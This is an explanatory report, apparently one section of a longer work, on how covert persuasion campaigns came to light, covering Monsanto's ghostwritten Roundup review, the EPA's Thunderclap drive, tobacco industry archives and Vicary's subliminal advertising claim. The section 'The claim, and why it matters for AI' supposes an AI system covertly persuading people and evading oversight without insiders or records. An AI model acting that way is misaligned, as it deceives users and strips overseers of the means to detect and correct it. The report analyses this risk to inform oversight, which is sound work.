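# How covert persuasion campaigns were exposed, and what that implies for AI persuaders

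## What counts as covert persuasion, and the ways it can come to light

Covert persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe, feel or choose while hiding the attempt's source, method or existence from them. Companies, government agencies and political operators have all practised it. Ordinary advertising, by contrast, is open. When a weedkiller advert carries the manufacturer's name, readers know it is meant to sell weedkiller and can allow for that.

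A review article published in 2000 in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluded that the weedkiller Roundup poses no health risk to humans. Three outside scientists signed it. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed emails from inside Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. In one, an employee proposed to save money on a new paper by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 article that way. The journal withdrew the article in November 2025, as Retraction Watch reports in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Alexander Kaurov, the researcher who asked for the retraction, told the Science Media Centre, in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that people had long treated the review as independent. The review's claim could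 be true, and an advert could make exactly the same one, but the review's readers, unlike an advert's, had no reason to allow for the seller's interest.

People still argue over this case. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, says the article's acknowledgements properly credited the company's scientists. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues ask the journal to reverse its decision. The retraction rests mostly on who wrote the article and its reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies, so it doesn't establish that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes cancer.

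### What is hidden, and from whom

US law has a working test for hidden sources like the one in Monsanto's emails, because Congress forbids federal agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied the test in *Environmental Protection Agency—Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted public support for a proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that simultaneously posts one prewritten message from the social media accounts of everyone who has signed up. On September 29, 2014, 980 accounts posted a message saying that clean water was important to "me" and that "I" supported the EPA's efforts. Thunderclap estimated the potential audience at about 1.8 million people.

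The EPA put its name on the sign-up page and advertised the drive on its own blog. GAO still called it covert propaganda, because the people who signed up were only passing the message on to their friends and followers, and nothing in it told those readers that the agency had written it. So a campaign is covert if its source is hidden from the people it targets, even when those who pass it along know the source.

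Persuasion can also be covert because its method is hidden, even if the target knows who is speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients are more likely to agree than if they were told it has a 10% fatality rate. The patient probably doesn't realise that the choice of wording affects the decision. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the extreme version.

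The existence of the attempt can be hidden too. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Diners see the food but may not realize that anyone is trying to influence them. US military doctrine makes a similar distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). A clandestine operation conceals the activity itself, while a covert one conceals who sponsors it, even if the activity is as visible as a coup. "Covert persuasion" here includes both kinds of concealment.

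Real cases mix these, and concealment comes in degrees. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulation in conversations with AI systems, contrasts a chatbot's stated intent, such as helping or informing, with a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user talking. When the hidden intent is to sell, the user knows they are talking to a chatbot but not that the conversation is a sales pitch.

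### Why "covert persuasion" and not "manipulation"

Much of the writing on this subject, including most of the writing on AI, uses the word "manipulation". Manipulation and covert persuasion overlap, but neither contains the other. In an influential 2019 philosophical account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that plenty of manipulation happens in full view. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and neither is someone who guilt-trips another person. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but the nagging teenager's intention is obvious too.

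Conversely, a campaign can hide its source without obviously manipulating anyone. The EPA's message, for example, may have been entirely sincere and accurate.

Researchers who test AI models usually build a moral judgement into their definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar distinction but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. For a history of how campaigns came to light, the narrower idea is easier to work with because an email can establish who wrote an article. Deciding whether the article bypassed anyone's reason would require a theory that philosophers haven't agreed on.

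### Five routes of exposure

A route of exposure is the kind of evidence by which outsiders first learned of a campaign. There are five to consider.

- An insider discloses it, an insider being a person who knows of a campaign through working for those who run it. *Example:* *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of medical journal papers on how tobacco companies tried to steer research on smoking, drew in part on company documents from an anonymous source.
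- A court or regulator compels the persuader to hand over records. In a lawsuit this happens at the stage that lawyers call discovery. *Example:* the Monsanto emails came out through litigation.
- The persuader itself says so. *Example:* the EPA announced its Thunderclap drive on its own blog, though the announcement did nothing for the people who later read the message.
- Outsiders investigate, whether by undercover reporting or by following technical traces. *Example:* in August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described a fake research institute that it had traced to operators in Russia.
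- People notice or measure a change in those persuaded. *Example:* in 1991 researchers reported that Camel's share of the cigarette market among children had jumped after the brand adopted a cartoon camel.

The fake institute was investigated from outside. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company began with AI-generated social media posts that promoted an "International Burke Institute", supposedly based in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality, but an article on their website called Germany's former three-party government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so a machine had probably translated the text from one of them. OpenAI also checked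 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. It could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

The routes by which covert persuasion comes to light can overlap. Internal documents, meaning the records a persuader makes for its own use, can reach outsiders through a defector or a court, and recently some have reached them through an AI company. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their campaign for their bosses, which exposed internal documents to an outside company without a leak or a lawsuit. This seems best classed as outside investigation, although the investigators found the kind of document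 that a court might otherwise have had to order the persuader to produce.

The cartoon camel advertisements for Camel cigarettes are an awkward example of covert persuasion, because they were public. The open question was whom they influenced. DiFranza and colleagues (1991), in *RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children*, compared the brands that teenage smokers preferred before the campaign and three years into it. They put Camel's share of the children's market at 0.5% before and 32.8% after. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, cites company documents that show a smaller rise, from 2.4% of the market among 14–17-year-olds in 1979 to 13.3% of the teenage market in 1993. Evidence about the company's intent came later, from records in a lawsuit over the campaign. Coughlin and Janecek (1998), in *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents*, used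 those records to argue that the company had been desperate to compete for customers aged 14 to 24. They were lawyers at the firm that had brought the suit, so theirs is one side's reading.

### Existence, intent and effect

When a campaign comes to light, people tend to confuse whether it existed, what its makers intended, and whether it worked. A piece of evidence can answer one of these questions without answering the others. In the camel case, the 1991 survey bears on whether the advertisements worked, and the company's records bear on what the company intended.

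Russia's social media campaign during the 2016 US election most clearly shows the gap between establishing a campaign's existence or intent and establishing its effect. The campaign's existence is well documented, and investigators and researchers broadly agree that the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen political division. But *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found no meaningful relationship between how many Russian posts a person could have seen and any change in that person's attitudes, polarisation or vote. The study surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

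Some of their other numbers make this less surprising. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. In the last month before the election, the average feed held about 4 posts a day from those accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The result covers only one platform, and the researchers could tell which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read. They could also have missed a small effect. Still, this evidence doesn't support inferring from the campaign's size and purpose that it must have changed minds.

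When nobody has measured a campaign's effect, people usually cite its reach instead. Investigators often grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six levels describe how far an operation spread, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI put the fake institute at the low end of level three, meaning that it appeared on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Retraction Watch's count of 614 citations for the Roundup review similarly shows that other authors used the article. Nobody knows how many of them would have thought differently about glyphosate without it.

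### How to measure a change of mind

To measure a campaign's effect, you need to know what would have happened without it. You can estimate this using a control group of comparable people whom the campaign did not reach.

Suppose researchers split 200 people at random into two groups of 100. For a month, one group sees messages in favour of a new tax and the other, the control group, does not. Everyone rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100, before and after. The first group's average rises from 50 to 60, while the control group's rises from 50 to 56, perhaps because of something in the news. The messages therefore account for 4 points of the first group's 10-point rise, and the other 6 would have happened anyway.

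Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people differ from one another to begin with. The effect size, which researchers write as *d*, takes this into account by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If that spread is 20 points, then

*d* = (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2

Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the messages would be the stronger supporter about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. With only 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so a study needs many more people to detect such an effect reliably.

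Comparing people who saw more of a campaign with people who saw less shows its effect only if the two groups are otherwise similar. Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. If they had simply compared the votes of heavily and lightly exposed users, the Russian accounts would have appeared to win Trump many votes he already had. They instead tracked how each person's answers changed over time and adjusted for differences between people, which helps but is weaker than assigning people to groups at random. DiFranza and colleagues had a harder problem, because almost every American teenager had probably seen Joe Camel. They compared teenagers with adults, and teenage smokers with those of three years earlier, but other things may also have changed over those years.

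### The claim, and why it matters for AI

This report tests the claim that covert campaigns are exposed through insiders and records rather than through changes in what their targets believe. If the claim is right, the date of exposure should depend on when somebody talked or a court ordered the files opened, and the people persuaded should mostly have been the last to find out. Cases in which the targets, or researchers measuring them, raised the alarm first would count against it.

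People in an organisation have to coordinate, which creates witnesses and written records. The Roundup review stood for 17 years before the emails came out, and those emails existed because a Monsanto employee had to explain a plan to colleagues. Similarly, the Chinese operators wrote performance reviews because they had bosses to report to.

An AI system that tried to persuade people for its own purposes might involve far fewer insiders and produce far fewer records. It would have no colleague who could resign and call a reporter, and it might never need to write a memo, although the computers it ran on could keep logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a related concern, that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where people lose control of them. If covert campaigns have mostly been exposed through insiders and records, an AI persuader would lack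 what exposed the earlier ones. The absence of insiders would matter much less if changes in people's opinions could be detected directly.

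## The tobacco industry: a leaked box and court-ordered archives

For more than forty years the big American cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Much of this persuasion was open, in advertisements and interviews that carried the companies' names. But some of the seemingly independent research and expert opinion on their side came from people their lawyers had picked, or from texts their own staff had written. The companies also hid that many of their scientists didn't believe the public message. Outsiders learned most of this between 1994 and 1998, first from papers a paralegal had copied and then from a lawsuit that opened about 35 million pages of company files.

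### The Frank Statement and the research council

In December 1953, after published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the leading manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Tobacco Companies Created the Disinformation Playbook*, they agreed to pay jointly for a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, to answer the health charges. The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers in January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. In it, the companies questioned the research, called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into the charges. In a surviving draft, according to Trinity College's online exhibit *Fake News*, editors struck out a paragraph that promised to share all the findings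 with the public.

The companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to hand out the research money. A board of outside experts was supposed to choose projects on scientific merit alone. By 1993 the council had given out more than $223 million, and in court the companies' lawyers cited this spending as proof that the industry was honestly looking for the truth.

*Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding*, a *Los Angeles Times* article from May 1994, reported that those lawyers also made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations in the 1970s and 1980s without going through the expert board. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company, told his chairman that one purpose was to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before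 legislatures. After Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University, failed to get ordinary council funding in 1981, the lawyers paid for his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. He also testified for the industry in Congress.

In 1980, when Californians voted on a measure to restrict smoking, a group that opposed it issued a paper quoting several recipients of special-project money, who played down the dangers of secondhand smoke. The paper didn't mention their ties to the industry. *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking* (Glantz, Landman and Cortese, 2008) describes a project from the same period, Social Costs/Social Values (1979–1989), in which the multinational companies quietly relied on the authority of social scientists to change how people thought about smoking.

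The people involved have defended what they did. Rothschild told the *Los Angeles Times* that nobody had restricted what he found and that there was "no quid pro quo". Carl Seltzer, a regular recipient who argued that smoking doesn't cause heart disease, said the council had also supported research that went against the companies' interests. The companies' own files lend this some support, since they show that at least some of the council's research was outside the lawyers' control. In 1977 Pepples was "jarred" to learn that the council had paid for attempts to produce tumours in mice using condensed tobacco smoke.

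Pepples also saw a use for the council's independence. In 1978 he wrote that a cigarette company had to keep up with the science, but that if work in its own laboratories went wrong, the results could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". He thought it safer to have somebody else do the work at a distance. The special projects were harder to reconcile with the companies' public statements. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a paper in the medical journal JAMA, concluded from internal documents that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of outside projects.

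### The Boddewyn reports

The clearest example of a hidden source is a report on whether bans on tobacco advertising work. The International Advertising Association published it in 1983 and a revised edition in 1986. The cover credited the introduction and editing to J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor at Baruch College in New York. The report covered 16 countries, 15 of which had no tobacco advertising or had banned it, and concluded that no ban had come with a significant fall in smoking.

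Paul Bingham, who worked for Brown & Williamson's parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), had written the Boddewyn report. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) describes how this came out. In January 2002, a Quebec court was hearing tobacco companies' challenge to Canada's tobacco law. Maurice Regnier, a government lawyer, asked a witness, an industry consultant, whether he knew that Bingham had ghost-written the report. The consultant said he had no idea. Regnier then read out a document signed by Bingham, which referred to the booklet by Boddewyn, "which I ghost-wrote for him in nineteen eighty-six".

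A tobacco company's lawyer objected to putting the document in the court's public record because his side had handed it over under a confidentiality order. The document remained unavailable to the public, but Davis came across a transcript of the hearing during a study of tobacco testimony. In May 2007 he searched an online archive of industry papers for "Boddewyn". He read the first 200 of the 3,304 results, then ran narrower searches to follow up on what he had found.

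Two of the papers fitted what Regnier had read out. One was a 1983 industry update. Under the heading "Bingham Paper", it described final arrangements with Boddewyn and the advertising association for a monograph on advertising bans. The other was a January 1986 memo from INFOTAB, the industry's international information centre. Its staff had just received the updated manuscript from Bingham and wanted to thank him. They called the booklet "invaluable" in the debate over advertising.

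Boddewyn's connection to the industry was never a complete secret. The preface to the 1986 edition attributed the report to "industry sources", although readers couldn't tell whether that meant the tobacco or the advertising industry. In 1989 he wrote in a journal that he was biased because he had been a paid expert witness for tobacco companies. The same year he told Congress in a footnote that the tobacco industry had financed the 16-country study. A careful reader could therefore have discovered within six years who paid for the report, but it took 25 years for the public to learn that a cigarette company's employee had written it.

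By then, Boddewyn had presented the findings at US House of Representatives hearings in 1986, 1987 and 1989. Before the 1989 hearing, the Tobacco Institute, the American manufacturers' trade association, asked for him and three other academics to appear as witnesses, and its staff were available to arrange press interviews.

The study's method was also weak. Smoking might have risen faster if the advertising had continued, as Boddewyn himself acknowledged to Congress in 1986, and the report didn't allow for changes in price or income. Davis contrasts it with a study by Saffer and Chaloupka of 22 mostly wealthy countries, which did allow for them and found that comprehensive bans can reduce smoking while partial bans do little. A reader with statistical training could have objected to the report's method in 1983 but couldn't have worked out from the text that Bingham wrote it.

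### From the first lawsuits to a box from "Mr. Butts"

Smokers began suing the tobacco companies in 1954. For decades the companies won every case and handed over almost none of their internal documents, according to Walburn (1999) in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Walburn was one of the lawyers who later represented the state of Minnesota against the companies. But in the 1980s, the New Jersey lawsuit *Cipollone* and other personal injury cases produced about 1.7 million pages of these documents.

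Some of this material was already damaging. In a trial over the death of a New Jersey smoker, the plaintiff's side introduced a 1974 memo by the research director of Lorillard, another cigarette company. In it, the director admitted that the industry had chosen its joint research projects for purposes such as public relations and its position in lawsuits.

Another set of papers came from John Hill, the founding senior partner of Hill & Knowlton, who donated his files to an archive in Wisconsin shortly after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The files included confidential memos about the campaign, and the archive kept them sealed until 1989. Cummings and Pollay suggest in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that Hill may have had moral qualms and meant the papers to come out eventually. The only evidence is that he seems too capable to have donated them by mistake.

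The leak that made the news came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal. A law firm that represented Brown & Williamson hired him in 1988 to help review millions of pages from the company and BAT and pick out whatever might hurt the company in court. The firm laid him off in 1992, but he had kept copies of thousands of pages. The following year Williams, who had been a heavy smoker, learned that he had a serious heart condition. He told the firm he had the documents and would return them. He also blamed his condition on the stress of reading them and threatened to sue unless the firm settled, but the firm sued him for theft.

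Williams's motives were mixed, but the papers were genuine. By May 1994 copies had reached two members of Congress and several newspapers. On May 12 a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and a well-known critic of the industry. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts", after a cartoon character who tries to talk children into smoking. A month earlier the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive.

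*The cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996) follows the box through the courts. Glantz told Weiner that he had no legal strategy. His office was the size of a broom closet and journalists kept asking to see the papers, so he put the box in the university library. The librarians could admit only one reader at a time, and they decided to scan the papers and put them on a CD-ROM and later on the web.

Brown & Williamson found out in January 1995, when a lawyer suing the company in Mississippi tried to use the documents and told the court they were already in a public library. The company's lawyers visited the library, demanded the papers back and asked for the names of everyone who had read them. They also sent investigators to watch the reading room. Glantz said the demand settled any doubt that the papers were authentic.

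When the library refused, the company sued. It argued that the papers were stolen property, but the library held only copies, so nothing was missing from the company's files. The company was in effect asking the courts to stop the university from publishing information, which American courts are reluctant to do. On June 29, 1995, the California Supreme Court turned the company down, and within a day the library began posting the documents online.

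On July 19 JAMA published five papers by Glantz and his colleagues on what the documents contained. More than two dozen commercial publishers rejected the group's book, several because their lawyers feared a lawsuit that the publisher might win but couldn't afford. The University of California Press eventually accepted it.

Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, is now probably the most famous tobacco insider, but he came forward publicly after the leak. CBS recorded an interview with him for *60 Minutes*, and then its lawyers stopped the broadcast. Weiner points out that the company hadn't even needed to threaten the network. By contrast, it went to court over the library's copies of the leaked documents and still could not suppress them. Wigand also gave evidence in Mississippi's case against the industry, which the film *The Insider* later made famous. His account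 mattered as testimony, but by the time of the dispute at CBS anyone with an internet connection could read the company's memos.

### How Minnesota opened the files

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what the state and the insurer had spent on treating smokers. The plaintiffs asked for documents in more than a dozen categories, including research on nicotine, marketing studies and policies on destroying documents. Walburn recalls that the companies' lawyers said they didn't understand some of the phrases in the requests, such as "smoking and health". The documents later arrived by the truckload, with thousands of pages about tobacco beetles mixed in, and her team read them one page at a time.

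Two of the disputes went as far as the US Supreme Court. One was over indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their own files, which the other side could use to find documents. Minnesota's lawyers needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the indexes.

The other dispute was over legal privilege. American law normally lets a client keep communications with its lawyers confidential, and the companies had claimed this protection for a great deal of scientific material. The courts rejected many of these claims because the documents contained science, not legal advice. They ordered the release of others under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection from documents that relate to an ongoing crime or fraud. The companies handed over about 40,000 documents they had claimed were privileged, most of them near the end of the trial.

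One document, dated September 1955, was a review of studies on smoking and lung cancer by a scientist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds. He reported research that put the risk of lung cancer about 50 times higher in people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day than in non-smokers. The review had sat in lawyers' files for forty years.

The trial began in January 1998 and ended in a settlement on May 8. The companies paid money, gave up cigarette billboards and agreed to keep a public depository of their documents, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). They said they had settled because they couldn't get a fair trial in Minnesota. The court made no finding of guilt or innocence.

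The settlement gave the public more access than the trial had. According to the World Health Organization's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002), the state used only about 2,000 documents in court. The rest of the 35 million pages became public because the companies agreed to release everything they had handed over. If the case had ended in a verdict, much of that material might have stayed confidential, like Bingham's admission in Quebec.

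In November 1998 the industry reached a similar agreement with 46 states, the Master Settlement Agreement. It required the companies to put the documents on the internet and to add papers from later lawsuits until 2010. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes that the agreement did not cover some manufacturers, including Japan Tobacco. *Open doorway to truth*, a 2009 retrospective on the Minnesota trial, puts the total released under the two settlements at about 70 million pages.

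The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about subjects including the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. She ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first ones appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

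### How the leak and the lawsuits fed each other

Brown & Williamson's law firm hired Williams because the company was worried about being sued. His job was to help find the company's most dangerous papers, and he made copies of them. Without the lawsuits, there might have been no convenient collection to leak, since 4,000 random pages from a cigarette company would mostly have been dull.

Cummings and Pollay credit published analyses of the leaked documents with making further discovery easier for plaintiffs in later cases. One likely reason is that Glantz and his colleagues had described how Brown & Williamson sent damaging research to its legal department so that it could claim privilege, and Minnesota's lawyers had to defeat privilege claims of this kind. During the case, they also found their own evidence of the industry lawyers' role. In a 1978 note, an official at the Council for Tobacco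 Research suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

The leak could also have ended the search early. Walburn recalls that in 1994 many lawyers around the country thought the Williams papers were enough. Her team guessed that the best documents were still with the companies or their lawyers, and kept looking.

It's hard to say how much would have come out without Williams. The *Cipollone* case and others had already produced 1.7 million pages without a leak, and a court could have compelled Minnesota's 35 million pages without one too. But four years before the settlement, the leak gave the public and the plaintiffs a clear idea of what the companies were hiding. MPR News' *STANTON GLANTZ...anti-tobacco researcher from University of California-San Francisco* (1998) compared the leaked papers to a glimpse through a keyhole and the Minnesota trial to knocking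 down the door.

Researchers still use the collection at UCSF, which now includes papers from e-cigarette companies, which have also been through litigation. In September 2025, *Efforts to Secure Nicotine and Cannabis Product Placements in Popular Media* used internal documents from the e-cigarette maker Juul to study how Juul and two related brands, Ploom and Pax, tried to get their products into popular media. Researchers have also studied internal documents from other industries. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions*, published in September 2026, examines the drug company Mallinckrodt through an archive of opioid litigation papers that held about 5.4 million documents a year earlier.

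Researchers mostly work by searching the archive for a few terms, reading the results, and adding the names and project titles they find to later searches. According to *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants*, a December 2025 paper on breast cancer, they typically review the first 50 to 350 documents when a search returns too many. Much of the archive has probably never been read carefully.

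### What outsiders already knew

Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without an insider's help, decades before anyone exposed the tobacco industry's persuasion campaign. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that in 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer. On January 11, 1964, his successor released an expert committee's report that reached the same conclusion. The report led to warning labels and restrictions on advertising.

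Critics had also suspected the campaign well before the leak, calling the research council a public relations ploy meant to keep up the appearance of a scientific debate. They were largely right, but the companies could deny it because outsiders could see only the grants and the published papers. Critics needed the lawyers' letters to show that lawyers had chosen some of the projects.

Only internal records could show what the companies knew. In 1958 three British scientists toured the United States and Canada, met representatives of nearly every American tobacco company, and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A BAT scientist wrote in 1961 that smokers were nicotine addicts. The following year a scientist at R.J. Reynolds described the evidence against cigarettes as "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side as "scant". Forty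 years after the British visit, industry witnesses at the Minnesota trial still testified that nobody had proved the link to lung cancer.

Even specialists hadn't guessed how much the companies knew. Richard Hurt, who ran the Mayo Clinic's Nicotine Dependence Center, was the first witness in the Minnesota trial. He testified that he "had not even dreamed" that the companies had done so much work on nicotine, particularly on manipulating it through the cigarette's chemistry, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says*. He could not have learned what was in the companies' laboratories by studying nicotine or the people addicted to it.

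The records also contain direct evidence of intent. In 1980 an executive at the Tobacco Institute wrote that addiction was a dangerous subject in court, because the industry couldn't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 review, describes a 1989 planning document prepared for a large British tobacco company. The document showed that the companies knew voluntary limits on marketing didn't work, and promoted them anyway to avoid mandatory ones.

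Some inferences from the papers are stronger than others. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, the first of the five JAMA papers, argued that the lawyers' habit of steering scientists away from certain research was inconsistent with the companies' professed doubts about harm and addiction. The reasoning was that a company that really doubted the danger would have had nothing to fear from new studies. But it seems possible for a company to doubt that its product is harmful and still avoid research that a jury might misread. The statements by the companies' own scientists are better evidence, because they don't depend on guessing at the lawyers' motives.

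### Whether the campaign changed minds

The companies' files are much weaker evidence that the campaign worked. INFOTAB's staff called the Boddewyn booklet invaluable, and an industry lawyer passed on reports that Seltzer's 1979 trip to Australia had been "a great success". But the staff and the lawyer both had reason to think well of projects their side had arranged.

*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) examines how the companies approached an expert committee that was advising the US government on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, hired lobbyists to find a way into the process, and its lawyers compiled detailed reports on the committee's members. The committee's staff invited the companies to contribute scientific information. The companies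 liked the final report, which came out in 2001.

Tan and colleagues checked about 1,000 relevant industry documents against 80 files from the committee's parent organisation. They still concluded that the evidence could not establish cause and effect, so the committee might have written the same report if the companies had not tried to influence it.

The campaign's effect on the public is even harder to establish. In January 1954, Gallup found that 41% of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1999, 92% did. Belief rose despite the companies' efforts to prevent it, but it might have risen faster without the campaign, and a delay of even a few years would have mattered a great deal to people who kept smoking. The Frank Statement ran in 258 cities and the industry's message reached the whole country, so there was no unexposed group of Americans to use as a comparison.

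The companies had reason to say that the campaign hadn't fooled anyone, because smokers who had always known the risk would have a weaker claim that the companies had deceived them. At the Minnesota trial, Geoffrey Bible, the head of Philip Morris, testified that he felt "everybody in the world believes smoking causes disease", but declined to say that he believed it himself.

The nearest thing to a measurement came much later. In *Manufacturing doubt*, Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2021) tested the tobacco industry's decades-old technique of drawing attention to other possible causes of a disease. Some participants read a real statement about the harms of tobacco, alcohol, sugary drinks or fossil fuels from an industry or an education charity it funded. Others read a statement on the same subject from an independent scientific or non-governmental body. No participant knew where the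 statement came from, according to *Industry arguments fuel public uncertainty* by SPECTRUM, the research group that led the study. The researchers asked participants how certain they were about the risk.

The industry statements left people more uncertain about the risk or more confident in a false belief about it, especially people who knew less about the subject. Maani and colleagues describe this study, which came 67 years after the Frank Statement, as the first independent assessment of whether industry misinformation works. They write that researchers had previously inferred the effect from sources such as industry documents.

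The experiments provide little evidence about the historical campaign because they tested how people in the 2020s reacted to short texts, and tobacco was only one of the four subjects. They can't show how many smokers in 1965 put off quitting because of something they read in a newspaper. They also don't show how much concealing the source contributed, because none of the participants knew whose statements they were reading. To measure that, researchers would have to show some people the same statement with the company's name on it.

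## The subliminal advertising hoax: failed tests and an admission

On September 12, 1957, a market researcher named James Vicary told a press conference in New York that he had raised a cinema's popcorn sales with messages nobody could see. He said he had installed a tachistoscope, a device that projects images very briefly, in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, and that it flashed "eat popcorn" or "drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during the film. After six weeks and 45,699 customers, he said, popcorn sales had risen 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales 18.1%. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013), a review of Charles Acland's history of the affair, gives these figures.

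There's no good evidence that Vicary's subliminal flashes increased sales. He had just started a company to sell the technique, and he misled people about his power to influence them.

### A result nobody could check

The increases were relative to the cinema's "usual sales", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Radford's *Under the Threshold* (2007). So Vicary had no control group. If a popular film had brought in 50% more people, popcorn sales would have risen by about 50% even if the messages had no effect. A fairer test would have switched the messages on and off on randomly chosen nights and compared sales per customer.

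The attendance figure is also odd. It works out to nearly 1,100 people a day for six weeks, and Acland thinks it may have been a "wild estimate".

Vicary never published the study. Rogers (1992), in *How a Publicity Blitz Created The Myth of Subliminal Advertising*, complains that Vicary announced his discovery to the major media with no scientific validation. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, recounts that the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed Vicary in 1958 for his data and a detailed description of his procedures. One of the most detailed accounts available to other researchers was in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren. In the summer of 1958, three psychologists at the University of Michigan dismissed the cinema test as vague and uncontrolled, Scientific American reported at the time.

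Politicians mostly worried about what would happen if the technique worked. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that about 20 members of Congress had written to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, by early November 1957. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising.

Some people in advertising were less impressed. In *Subliminal Projection*, a December 1957 column, the agency executive Weir pointed out that a weak message would cost an advertiser as much to project as a strong one. He had seen a demonstration and doubted that the words could register at all against a mostly white picture, such as a film about climbing Everest.

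### Demonstrations and a challenge

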